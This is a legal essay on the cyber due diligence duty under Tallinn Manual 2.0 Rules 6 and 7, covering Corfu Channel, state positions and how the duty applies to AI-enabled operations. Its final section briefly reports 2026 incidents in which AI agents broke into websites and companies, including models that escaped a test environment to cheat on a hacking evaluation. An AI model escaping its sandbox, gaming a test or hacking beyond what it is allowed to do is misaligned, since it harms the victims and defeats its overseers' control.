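# The duty of due diligence in cyberspace (Tallinn Manual 2.0, Rules 6 and 7) and its application to dangerous AI

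## What the rule says and where it comes from

Due diligence, in international law, is the standard of reasonable care that a state must show in preventing or stopping harm to other states. In cyberspace, the question is what a state must do when someone else, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service renting servers there, uses its territory or networks to attack another country. The usual starting point is Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law that independent experts published in 2017. Governments disagree on whether the two rules bind them. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, took up the wider concept in 2025, according to its *Due diligence in international law*. Its rapporteur's first report covers cyberspace alongside environmental, human rights and humanitarian law, as Oyarzabal (2026), a member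 of the Commission, noted.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The judgment usually cited for the duty concerns naval mines. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, along a route that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked again in early 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Albanian Bay of Saranda, and the other destroyer, *Volage*, struck another after taking the *Saumarez* in tow. Forty-four sailors died, by Britain's count, and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 recently laid moored mines in the same stretch of Albanian water.

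In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice never found out who had laid the mines. Britain formally alleged that Albania had, but offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain relied more on the theory that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its chief witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers at the port of Sibenik shortly before the explosions. The judges did not think this proved where the mines went, and said that so grave a charge required more certainty.

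That left the fallback argument that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. The state may still have to explain itself, and it cannot simply plead ignorance. Control also affects how the victim may prove its case. Because outsiders can rarely get direct evidence from inside another state's borders, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

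Some of those inferences came from Albania's behaviour. It had kept a close watch on the channel since at least May 1946, when one of its batteries fired towards two British cruisers, and just before the explosions its look-out posts had orders to report every movement. Once the minefield was discovered, the Albanian government protested very strongly against the British sweep but did not complain about whoever had mined its waters. Nor did it set up an inquiry, as Greece did at once. The other inferences came from geography. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, the laying must have taken at least two hours, and Albania itself said it had look-out posts above the spot. The court's naval experts ran a test there with a blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night in January 1949, and observers at one of the posts could see and hear it. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid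 the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

Albania therefore had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. If the mines were laid only the night before, there might not have been time for a general notice. But a look-out reported the squadron at about one o'clock, and the Albanian authorities did nothing between then and shortly before three, when the *Saumarez* hit a mine. The International Court of Justice's unofficial summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, gives the vote against Albania as eleven to five and the number of dead as 45 (Britain counted 44). Although Albania's fault was an omission, the judges held it responsible for the explosions, the damage and the deaths, and said that it owed compensation.

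In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice based Albania's duties on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its ...". Lawyers later applied this last obligation, known as the Corfu Channel principle, to cyberspace.

### The Tallinn Manual 2.0 and its two rules

In 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet-era war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and a wave of cyber operations hit the country in response. Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, recalls that international lawyers were badly prepared for it. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, then commissioned a manual on cyber warfare, published in 2013, and a much larger second edition that also covers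 peacetime. The second edition contains 154 rules, each with a commentary. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, directed the project.

Schmitt stresses in his introduction to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that it is not an official document and gives only the opinions of experts acting in a personal capacity, not those of NATO or any government. The experts had to agree unanimously on the wording of every rule, and all of them took the rules (apart from those that expressly rest on a treaty) to state customary international law as it stood in June 2016. Custom is unwritten law, formed by general practice that states accept as law, and it binds them without any treaty. Delegations from more than fifty states and international organisations also commented unofficially on the drafts at meetings in The Hague. A rule in the manual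 binds states as custom only if the experts described custom correctly; neither their agreement nor the delegations' comments can make it binding.

Rule 6 requires a state to "exercise due diligence in not allowing" its territory, or any other territory or cyber infrastructure that its government controls, to be used for cyber operations that "affect the rights of, and produce serious ..." other states. This is the wording in Jensen's *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an account by one of the experts. A law-review comment by Patrick (2019), *Debugging the Tallinn Manual 2.0's Application of the Due Diligence Principle*, has "might affect", which would extend the rule towards operations that only risk harm. Jensen's version fits better with Rule 7, which requires a state to take "all measures that are feasible in the circumstances" to end operations that actually affect another state's right and have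 such consequences.

### The elements of a breach

The *Due diligence* page of the CCDCOE's online guide to cyber law treats the elements of a breach as cumulative, so a state has not broken the rule if any one of them is missing.

The duty applies only if an act affects a legal right of another state; damage alone is not enough. In its national position (a government's published statement of how it thinks international law applies in cyberspace), Costa Rica gives ransomware and electoral interference as examples of acts that violate a state's sovereign rights. The culprit may be another state, a gang or a lone hacker. Patrick traces the coverage of non-state culprits to the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, in which the tribunal faulted Britain for letting the Confederacy, an insurgent force rather than a state, build warships in British ports.

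The act must also come from or through the state's territory or infrastructure under its control, though whoever carries it out can be anywhere. The Dutch government says that if the Netherlands is attacked through servers in another country, it may ask that country to shut them down, even if the attackers are elsewhere and no state is behind them.

Private hackers cannot, in general, violate international law, since its obligations here fall on states, so the test is whether the operation would have been unlawful had the host state carried it out itself. This test brings gangs within the rule but leaves out conduct that would have been lawful for the host state. For example, Austria, in the CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, regards it as lawful for a state's representatives to criticise another country's human rights record openly online. The rule therefore does not require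 a host state to stop a private website from doing the same.

The consequences must be serious and adverse, but the experts could not define this threshold exactly. They borrowed it by analogy from environmental law, rejected a minority's proposal of "significant" or "substantial" harm, and agreed that physical damage or injury is not necessary. The Czech Republic mentions interference with critical infrastructure and with hospitals. The experts also declined to add together the harm caused from different countries. A botnet, a network of hijacked devices, may be spread across dozens of states. Each state's share of an attack may then be too small to count even when the total harm is enormous, so that no state has a duty to act. Patrick calls this a flaw in the Manual. The result is hard to defend, though it also seems odd to hold a state legally responsible for hosting a few hundred infected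 cameras.

The state must have known of the operation or have had constructive knowledge of it, meaning that it should have known. Norway says a state is more likely to be at fault for missing publicly known, easily detected malware than for missing something sophisticated and new. The experts think a state has no duty to monitor networks to detect such operations. Patrick, like many lawyers, cites Corfu Channel for constructive knowledge, but the case is weaker support than that suggests. The judges mentioned what a state "ought to have known" only to say that control of territory does not prove it, and then inferred that Albania did know. New Zealand, which doubts that a binding cyber rule exists, would limit any such rule to actual knowledge.

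Finally, the state must have failed to take feasible measures, which Jensen describes as those "reasonably available and practical". The state chooses its own means. As Patrick reads the commentary, it may shut an operation down and arrest those responsible, or warn the target. It may even wait, if waiting will end the operation more decisively. A state without the skills may have to hire a private firm. For an operation still in preparation, the duty begins only when the state is reasonably sure that somebody has taken material steps to launch it. The experts did not require general preventive measures, and states disagree on this point.

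Due diligence is therefore an obligation of conduct, which means that a state must make the required effort but does not breach the duty merely because the effort fails. Patrick discusses two older judgments of the International Court of Justice that illustrate this. The Court found Iran in breach because it had the means to protect the American embassy in Tehran and did not use them. Nicaragua was not in breach for failing to stop arms crossing its territory to rebels in El Salvador, because the traffic was clandestine, the terrain difficult and the government's means limited.

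### A ransomware gang and its host

Austria's position illustrates the elements with an example. State A knows that a criminal hacker group on its territory is targeting other states. The group encrypts all the files of State B's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. State B traces the activity to State A but cannot clearly attribute it to State A, and it notifies State A. State A rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria concludes that State A has violated its due diligence obligation.

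The right at stake is State B's sovereignty. On Austria's account, sovereignty protects a state's inherently governmental functions from interference, and running a foreign ministry is surely one of those functions. The group works from State A's territory. If State A's own agents had locked the files, they would have violated State B's sovereignty, so the hypothetical test is also met.

Seriousness is less straightforward. Under Rule 6, State B would have to show serious adverse consequences, whereas Austria's general statement of the duty contains no separate harm threshold. State B could probably show them if a ministry had lost access to all its files, but might not be able to if the ministry had restored everything from backups within hours.

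At first State A knows about the gang, but not necessarily about this attack. The notification supplies most of the missing knowledge, and State A cannot then plead ignorance because it declined to look. Austria's standard for feasible measures is what one could expect of an average "good government" acting in good faith, including at the least a warning to the injured state. A state of almost any capacity would fall short of that standard if it refused to investigate. If State A had investigated competently and lost the trail, it would have done its duty, even though State B would still have no files.

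### What the injured state may do

The example also shows why victims care about the rule. Attribution is the legal finding that an act counts as the act of a particular state. In Austria's summary, a private group's act meets this test only if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or effective control. Victims often cannot prove this in cyberspace, just as Britain could not in 1949. Due diligence lets the victim complain instead about what the host state did once it knew, which is easier to establish. Japan and Norway both value the duty for this reason.

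A state in breach must stop the breach and make full reparation. Corfu Channel suggests that reparation may cover the damage done by the unknown third party, since the court held Albania responsible for the explosions themselves. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, meant to make the responsible state comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and the injured state must normally first call on the other state to comply and give notice of the measures it plans, although Austria would drop the notice requirement in urgent cases. A state may take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

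Jensen is more pessimistic. In his example, terrorists in one state attack a second state through the networks of a third, and the victim state cannot use countermeasures because a non-state actor is causing the harm. It has to wait while the other two governments decide whether to believe it and what they can feasibly do. Jensen is right as long as those governments are still honestly checking, since they have done nothing unlawful. But a government that knows about the attack and refuses to act has itself breached the duty, and Switzerland and Denmark both say that the victim may then take countermeasures against it.

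France accepts that a breach may justify countermeasures or a referral to the UN Security Council, but not the use of force. It expressly rejects the view, which it attributes to a majority of the Tallinn experts, that the victim of a large-scale cyberattack by a non-state group may act in self-defence against a host state that is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. Austria would allow self-defence if the host harbours or substantially supports the group, or has lost all authority over the territory, provided that the attack is grave enough to count as an armed attack. A victim's self-help can also be unlawful, as it was in Corfu Channel. Britain had swept the mines from Albanian waters against Albania's wishes and defended this as self-help. The judges held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, and treated Albania's failures only as extenuating circumstances.

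### The no-harm principle

Lawyers and governments often merge the Corfu Channel principle with the related no-harm principle, which requires a state to take care to prevent significant cross-border harm from its territory even when the activity causing the harm is lawful. The classic case is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941. Smelting was lawful, but fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farmland and forest across the border. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes such injury in another state.

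The International Court of Justice helped merge the two duties. In its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, on mills that Uruguay had authorised beside a river it shares with Argentina, the court traced the duty to prevent environmental damage to the sentence in Corfu Channel about a state knowingly allowing its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In its position on cyberspace, the African Union now cites Pulp Mills as confirming the Corfu Channel principle. Costa Rica keeps the duties separate. It recognises one concerning acts contrary to other states' rights, and another to take appropriate measures against significant transboundary harm, lawful or not. It extends the second to disinformation campaigns that injure individuals.

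Costa Rica's approach of separating the two duties is better, because they begin at different moments. The Corfu Channel principle requires a state to act when it knows, or should know, of a particular wrong, whereas the no-harm principle requires it to act on a risk, even one created by a lawful business. Rules 6 and 7 follow the Corfu Channel principle but take their harm threshold from the environmental cases, so a victim must show both an affected right and serious harm. Jensen gives practical reasons for caution about the environmental analogy: pollution is easier to see and trace than cyber operations, it often harms the host state before it reaches the neighbour, and governments seldom use proxies to pollute one another.

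## Whether the rule is binding law

When the Tallinn experts agreed in 2016 that Rules 6 and 7 stated existing customary law, few governments had published a view. Those that have since done so disagree. If the duty is law, a state that knowingly ignores a serious attack from its territory owes reparation and exposes itself to countermeasures. Under a voluntary norm, the victim could take only steps that were lawful anyway.

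### Governments that consider it binding

Supporters derive the duty from sovereignty. Estonia makes the typical argument that because a state has the exclusive right to control what happens on its territory, it must act when someone uses that territory to harm the rights of others. Estonia adds that without the duty, victims would be defenceless whenever they could not establish another state's responsibility. This second argument is a reason to want the rule but isn't evidence that it exists. The argument from sovereignty, however, is much older than the internet. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces it to the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928.

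France called the duty a customary obligation in 2019. That same year, the Netherlands called it an obligation in its own right, whose breach may be an internationally wrongful act, but acknowledged that not all countries agreed. Germany and Japan followed in 2021. In 2023, Ireland classed due diligence as a primary rule, meaning one that itself sets out what states must do, and adopted most of Rule 7's wording as the minimum. The Czech Republic used slightly more cautious wording in 2024, writing that due diligence "may be considered an obligation in its own right". The African Union's 2024 common position affirms the obligation and cites Corfu Channel and Island of Palmas.

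These governments hold that the judges in Corfu Channel applied a general rule, and that this rule covers a rented server as well as a minefield. None of them relies on a treaty about hacking. Germany says the principle is particularly relevant online because networks are so interconnected.

Counting the states that consider the rule binding requires care because their wording varies. The CCDCOE names twelve as examples, and could also have named Austria, Ireland, Denmark and Costa Rica, which all speak of an obligation. But Australia, one of the twelve, wrote only that a state aware of a wrongful act "should take reasonable steps" to end it. China's 2021 statement uses "shall", but it forbids activities that undermine "national security or interests", a far wider and vaguer category than acts contrary to another state's rights.

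### Governments that do not

In December 2020, Israel argued against a binding rule. It said that due diligence seems useful in environmental law because the state usually controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, for example by regulating a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. Computer emergency response teams, the national offices that handle cyber incidents, already exchange information and help one another voluntarily. Israel had seen no widespread practice beyond this, and none that rested on opinio juris, the belief of states that a practice is legally required.

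Private ownership does not distinguish networks from factories, since the smelter in the Trail Smelter case was also privately owned. Decentralisation is a stronger reason to treat networks differently. A government licenses power plants and knows where they are, but it does not license the routers that attackers hijack. Even so, Rule 6 applies only when the state knows or should know of an operation. Once a victim has identified a particular server, a government can often order the hosting company to disconnect it, much as it would deal with a factory.

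States have called due diligence a non-binding norm in UN documents. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that this indicates there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule. The United States wrote in the same year that it had not identified the practice and opinio juris for a general obligation, but added that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It gave no legal source for this "must", which probably expresses a political expectation, since it comes straight after a denial of the legal duty. Still, the statement suggests that the United States objects less to expecting states to take such steps than to attaching legal consequences when they don't.

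Argentina has gone further and denied that any such obligation exists in cybersecurity, according to Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. In 2020, New Zealand was "not yet convinced" that one exists. Its position may have changed since then, because *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), a notice from its foreign ministry (MFAT), lists due diligence as one of three areas that the government revised in June 2025.

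Canada is harder to classify. Its 2022 position says that a state that knows of malicious activity "is expected" to act, and the CCDCOE groups Canada with the states that treat due diligence as voluntary. But in a footnote Canada says that agreement on voluntary norms does not preclude a binding customary rule, and that it is still studying the matter.

### Two attempts to change the question

Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* that due diligence is a standard of conduct found in many different duties, and that both camps are therefore asking the wrong question. States would still have to take care even if there were no single rule called "cyber due diligence". They identify four sets of existing duties that require care: the Corfu Channel principle, the no-harm principle, the duty to protect human rights within a state's jurisdiction, and duties under humanitarian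 law (the law of armed conflict). All of these apply online, they say, unless states have made a rule to the contrary.

Kenny objects that states are either under a binding obligation or they are not, and that the first two duties need the same proof as the rule they are supposed to replace. This seems right for most disputes between states. The human rights and humanitarian duties are based on treaties, which bind their parties whether or not Rule 6 is binding. But human rights law mainly protects individuals, and most cyber operations take place outside armed conflict. In the earlier example of a ransomware gang that locks a foreign ministry's files, the injured state would still rely mainly on the Corfu Channel or no-harm principle, and the host state could deny that either applies online.

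Chircop (2018), in *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace*, accepts the Tallinn Manual's account of what diligence requires but proposes making due diligence a standard of attribution. The hackers' operation would count as the act of a host state that fell short, whereas under the Manual that state is responsible only for its own omission. The host of the ransomware gang would then be responsible for locking the files as well as for refusing to investigate. The victim would no longer have to prove who directed the gang, and could probably justify stronger countermeasures, since these must be proportionate to the wrong.

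But a state is normally responsible only for the conduct of its organs and agents. Chircop recognises the inconsistency. A special rule for cyberspace would have to override the normal one, and that special rule would itself need support from states. Japan and Norway value due diligence for nearly the opposite reason, that it spares the victim from having to attribute the attack. The change is also not obviously necessary to obtain compensation, since Albania owed compensation for the explosions themselves.

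### What the UN norm proves

In 2015, a UN Group of Governmental Experts on cyber security agreed by consensus that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for cyber operations that breach international law (paragraph 13(c) of its report). The group listed this among voluntary, non-binding norms, separate from the report's section on international law. The General Assembly endorsed the report, also by consensus.

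In 2021, a later group of experts from 25 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, explained that under the norm, a state that is aware of such an operation, or is notified of it in good faith, is expected to take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address it. This is close to what Rules 6 and 7 require, but without their threshold of serious harm. According to Kenny, delegates in a parallel UN working group open to all states could not agree on even non-binding language, and the subject ended up in the chair's summary.

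The experts wrote in 2021 that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other", so a government can endorse a voluntary norm without denying that the law already requires the same conduct. Kenny therefore reads too much into the voluntary label in treating it as clear evidence that states do not think themselves bound. Some governments evidently did not think the label had settled the matter. France had called due diligence a customary obligation two years before it joined the experts' consensus. In August 2021, a month after the report, the UN published a compendium of national contributions in which Norway described a customary obligation and the United States said it could not find one. Japan links norm 13(c) to its own legal obligation.

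The norm does weaken the case for custom in another way. A government that shuts down a botnet after a foreign request may think that the law requires this, or it may be honouring a voluntary commitment. Without the norm, supporters could more easily cite the shutdown as evidence of a legal duty.

### Whether there is enough practice

Custom requires practice as well as opinio juris. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice asked for practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including that of states "whose interests are specially affected".

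McDonald (2019), then an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argued that international law contains no general principle of due diligence. On this view, a primary rule may include a duty to take care, and only that rule determines how much care is required. Ridings (2026), the International Law Commission's rapporteur on the subject, says in the lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* that scholars have been moving in the same direction for decades. They used to describe due diligence as an obligation in itself and now tend to treat it as a standard attached to another obligation.

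Kenny argues that the International Court of Justice has found diligence duties only inside particular rules. On Kenny's reading, Albania's duty in Corfu Channel came from the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross territorial waters peacefully. In Pulp Mills, the court was interpreting a river treaty with the help of environmental custom. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide claim against Serbia, it cautioned that it was not laying down general law for every duty to prevent something. If Kenny is right, there is no general duty to carry over to cyberspace, and supporters of the rule must prove a new custom there.

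In Kenny's view, states have not accepted the duty as binding law. No state is known to have acted against a cyber operation from its territory because it believed that a duty of due diligence required it to. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand openly describe a policy of operating on foreign networks, and France and the Netherlands, which endorse the duty, conduct such operations too. The statements supporting the duty come mostly from European governments, which differ on what a state must know, what measures it must take and how serious the harm must be. Some of these statements may be attempts to create a rule rather than sincere reports of an existing one. Kenny also points out that Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, published an article in 2015 urging states to accept the duty and acknowledging their opposition, a year before the project's experts declared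 it existing law.

The argument from the cases is weaker than it looks. McDonald may well be right that diligence needs a primary rule to attach to, but the Corfu Channel principle is itself such a rule. The judges listed "every State's obligation" concerning its territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication. Britain had to invoke its right of innocent passage in order to complain, just as a state attacked by a ransomware gang must invoke its sovereignty. The court later relied on the sentence about "every State's obligation" in Pulp Mills, which would be odd if that sentence concerned only ships.

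One of Kenny's objections is that a general duty would extend binding law to areas that states have deliberately left to soft law, such as banking supervision, where one government's failure can cause a global crisis. But a bank's collapse does not ordinarily violate another state's legal rights, so the Corfu Channel principle would not apply. The objection is stronger against the no-harm principle, which does not require a violation of rights, if lawyers extend that principle from pollution to every kind of damage.

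If the principle is general, its supporters do not need to prove a separate custom for cyberspace, which would be harder. Police and response teams seldom explain the legal basis for taking down a server, so their silence proves little either way, and a state that hacks foreign networks may still think it has to restrain criminals at home. But whoever asserts a custom has to prove it, and supporters can point to very little practice that states have linked to a legal duty. The United States, Britain and Israel are also surely among the specially affected states.

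States' belief that a rule is law, known as opinio juris, is easier to show than state practice. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja argues that states' published positions on the law of armed conflict amount at least to opinio juris. If the same holds for due diligence, the African Union's statement is evidence for the rule, and the American and British statements are evidence against it. Kenny accepts that the growing number of supportive statements may be the start of a custom.

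The better view is that a state breaks existing law if it knows that someone is using its territory to violate another state's rights, could feasibly intervene, and does nothing. The case is weaker for constructive knowledge and for the exact threshold of harm in Rules 6 and 7, because governments that accept the duty disagree about both.

### Positions and negotiations since 2025

Only 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace as of October 2026, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. At the first substantive session of the UN's new cyber mechanism, the EU put the number at over 100, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The larger number includes states covered only by a collective text, such as the African Union's position or the EU's 2024 declaration. Neither figure counts the states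 that accept due diligence as binding. A collective text is weaker evidence than a national position of what each member would accept if another state invoked the rule against that member.

The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda* notes that Thailand, South Korea and Colombia issued positions before the UN working group on cyber security finished its work in 2025. In July 2026 UNIDIR held a pre-launch event for a position from Mauritius. These positions have not obviously changed the balance on due diligence. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* summarises the Thai, South Korean and revised New Zealand papers. It deals mainly with sovereignty, countermeasures and the law of war, and does not record any of the three states committing to a view on whether the duty is binding.

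After four years, the working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and agreed to set up the UN's first permanent mechanism for cyber security (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). The dispute has carried over to the new mechanism. In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed the legal status of due diligence as an open question, along with the conduct, knowledge and harm it involves. The International Law Commission may help to narrow these questions. In her first report to the Commission, Ridings acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposed to identify elements common to different areas of law, potentially including cyberspace.

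The Tallinn Manual is also under revision. According to the University of Reading, the CCDCOE has committed to host a third edition, with Schmitt again as director and Reading professor Marko Milanovic as the other general editor. Schmitt said one reason was that states are now taking positions on the law through their statements and practice. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Just Security's undated author page, *Marko Milanovic*, describes the project as ongoing. If the new experts keep the old requirement of unanimity, they will have to agree on whether Rule 6 still states existing law now that the United States, Britain and Israel have said it does not.

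## Cyber operations carried out with AI or by AI agents

Rules 6 and 7 refer to cyber operations without mentioning the tools used, so it should not matter whether a person typed the commands or an AI system generated them. In the national positions that the CCDCOE collects, Norway applies due diligence to hazardous activities "regardless of the nature of the activity", and Austria calls the duty a variable standard that may change with new technology. On this reading, the law needs no new rule for AI, because the existing one covers both a gang that uses a model to write ransomware and an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction) that breaks into a foreign network unprompted.

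Due diligence does not depend on attribution, so it can leave open the question of whose act a break-in was. Lawyers may disagree about that if an AI agent picked its own target. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into another company's systems, but that American law treats an AI agent's break-in very differently. An agent is not a legal person, but the company or customer running it can be the third party whose operation the host state must stop.

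### The incidents of 2026

Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international lawyer, lists several recent cases in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The incident became public only in September. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and tools. The models were being tested on their hacking ability at the time, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that they used a software vulnerability to escape the test environment so they could cheat on the test.

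Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their agents had also hacked companies after they were mistakenly given internet access during tests. Anthropic acknowledged three such break-ins, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of its model Claude. An OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government portal in June.

Each of these incidents set a company against another company or a government, and no state is known to have invoked due diligence against another over any of them. This is unsurprising because states have rarely described cyber operations against them as breaches of international law, according to Just Security. How the duty applies to AI agents therefore has to be inferred from the text of the rules, national positions and older cases.

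### Where the model runs

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Suppose an attacker in State B uses a model hosted in State A to break into a network in State C. Norway considers it irrelevant whether the attacker is on the host state's territory or is "making remote use of ICT infrastructure" there. A data centre is surely such infrastructure, so on this view State A cannot excuse itself by saying that the attacker is abroad. The obvious remedy is for State A to have the provider close the attacker's account.

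The connection to State A is weaker if the model only helps with preparation. When an agent on State A's servers sends the malicious commands itself, the operation comes from State A. If the model instead writes a program that the attacker later launches from State B, the operation comes from State B, although State A's infrastructure contributed to it. Norway's wording could still cover an attacker who keeps asking the model for help during the attack, but it is harder to apply to one who asked for code a month earlier.

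Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machines. An attacker who downloads such a model from a company in State A and runs it in State B uses nothing in State A during the attack. Norway's position does not cover State A in this case, and neither does the Dutch one, which requires either people or networks in the host state's territory. The duty falls on State B, or on whichever country the attacker rents servers in, regardless of where the developer trained the model.

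The best precedent for holding State A responsible anyway is the *Alabama* arbitration, which held Britain responsible for letting the Confederacy build warships there, even though the ships did their damage after leaving port. But the tribunal applied a definition of a neutral state's due diligence that Britain and the United States had written into a treaty, as Patrick explains. The ships were also built for a particular belligerent. By analogy, State A might breach its duty if it knowingly let a firm build a hacking model to order for a foreign gang.

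When a company releases a general-purpose model for anyone to download, State A knows of no particular operation that will use it and cannot recall the copies afterwards. Taking down the download page would not end an attack already under way. Any duty concerning the release itself would have to come from the no-harm principle, which concerns risks from lawful activities.

### A break-in that nobody intended

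The duty arises only if the operation would have been unlawful had the host state carried it out. When an AI agent breaks into a system unprompted, this test raises the question of whether a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident. Van Benthem imagines a state's defensive AI model carrying out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people deploying the model. Following the Tallinn Manual, the EJIL: Talk! article gives two ways to violate sovereignty: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. Neither definition refers to intent, but van Benthem treats whether the obligation includes an intent element as an open question.

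The ban on the use of force raises the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) considers a case in which a state sends a drone to kill a terrorist abroad, but faulty facial recognition selects a civilian instead. Buchan argues that such errors are particularly likely in cyberspace because networks are so integrated that an operation can easily spread to other countries. He adds that scholars have paid little attention to intention here because states that use conventional weapons usually do so intentionally.

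The stronger view is that an operation can violate sovereignty without intent. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of intent and leave the matter to each particular rule. The harm to the victim's network is also the same whether or not it was intended. Governments may, however, be reluctant to accept that every stray piece of malware puts them in breach. If intent were required, the host state could have run the same agent without breaking the law, so a private company's accident would fall outside Rule 6.

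However, intent matters less for due diligence than for a state's own operations. Suppose the victim has notified the host state and the agent is still inside the victim's network. If the host state had been running the agent itself, it could no longer call the intrusion an accident, because it would know about it and be letting it continue. Intent is a serious obstacle only when the operation ended before the host state heard of it, and in that case the state usually also lacked the knowledge that due diligence requires.

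A more basic objection is that sovereignty may not be an enforceable rule. Jensen quotes Gary Corn, then senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, who sees sovereignty as a principle underlying other rules, such as the bans on force and on intervention. A government that agrees with Corn would ask whether an incident involved force or coercion of the victim state. It would probably find neither in most of the 2026 incidents, and it is hard to see how an agent could coerce a state if nobody intended it to.

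### What the host government knew

A private company's knowledge does not count as the state's knowledge. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose models were responsible until OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own. During those five days, no government could have learned from Hugging Face's report that the attack came from its own territory.

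In Corfu Channel, the judges could infer Albania's knowledge from its look-out posts above the minefield. Governments do not ordinarily watch the inside of a data centre in this way, and the company holds the logs. Norway would attribute constructive knowledge to a state that would have become aware of the operation "in the normal course of events". Under this test, a government that does not normally see the logs would not have constructive knowledge, least of all when the company itself has noticed nothing. Knowledge is easier to infer after a specific complaint. A state that then refuses to ask the company for its logs behaves much as Albania did when it set up no inquiry.

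Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, would close the gap by making network monitoring part of due diligence, but acknowledges the implications for privacy and for states with little capacity. Few governments would accept this as existing law. Norway, Austria, the Czech Republic and New Zealand reject a general duty to monitor. Monitoring may also be a poor way to catch AI agents, because their traffic can look ordinary from outside. The company's logs are more likely to show what an agent was trying to do.

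Notification by the victim is therefore the most realistic way for a host state to learn of an operation. Japan presumes a duty to act after a "credible notification" that a group may be involved in an operation with serious consequences, although its example is a group that the host state supports. Even the United States, which denies a general legal obligation, says that a notified state must take reasonable steps. For a hosted model, a credible notification would probably need to give times and network addresses, so that the government can ask the provider a precise question. The government then needs time to check, and an agent can finish its work before the check is complete, so Rule 7's requirement that states end operations is of little use against an intrusion that lasts an hour.

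### Adding up small attacks

AI makes it easier to attack many small targets at once, and each attack may do too little damage to trigger the duty of due diligence. Patrick describes "serious adverse consequences" as a "fairly high threshold", and Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. A thousand attacks that each lock one clinic's appointment system might never reach that threshold, even though a single attack with the same total effect would.

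Under the theory of accumulation of events, acts that are individually too slight to breach an obligation may together breach it if they can all be attributed to a single state (Opinio Juris, *Deterring the Next Invasion*, 2023). Victims turn to due diligence when they cannot attribute the attacks to a state, but the host state's failures to act are still attributable to it. If it ignored fifty notifications about the same gang, the victim could argue that this was one continuing failure and that the damage should be counted as a whole.

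In *The Accumulation of Events Doctrine in Contemporary Challenges*, Lubin and O. Y. (2026) apply the doctrine to AI-enabled ransomware, so that many attacks may form a single wrong. They write that international law "must adapt" to ensure accountability for the cumulative injury, so their argument is at least partly a proposal for reform.

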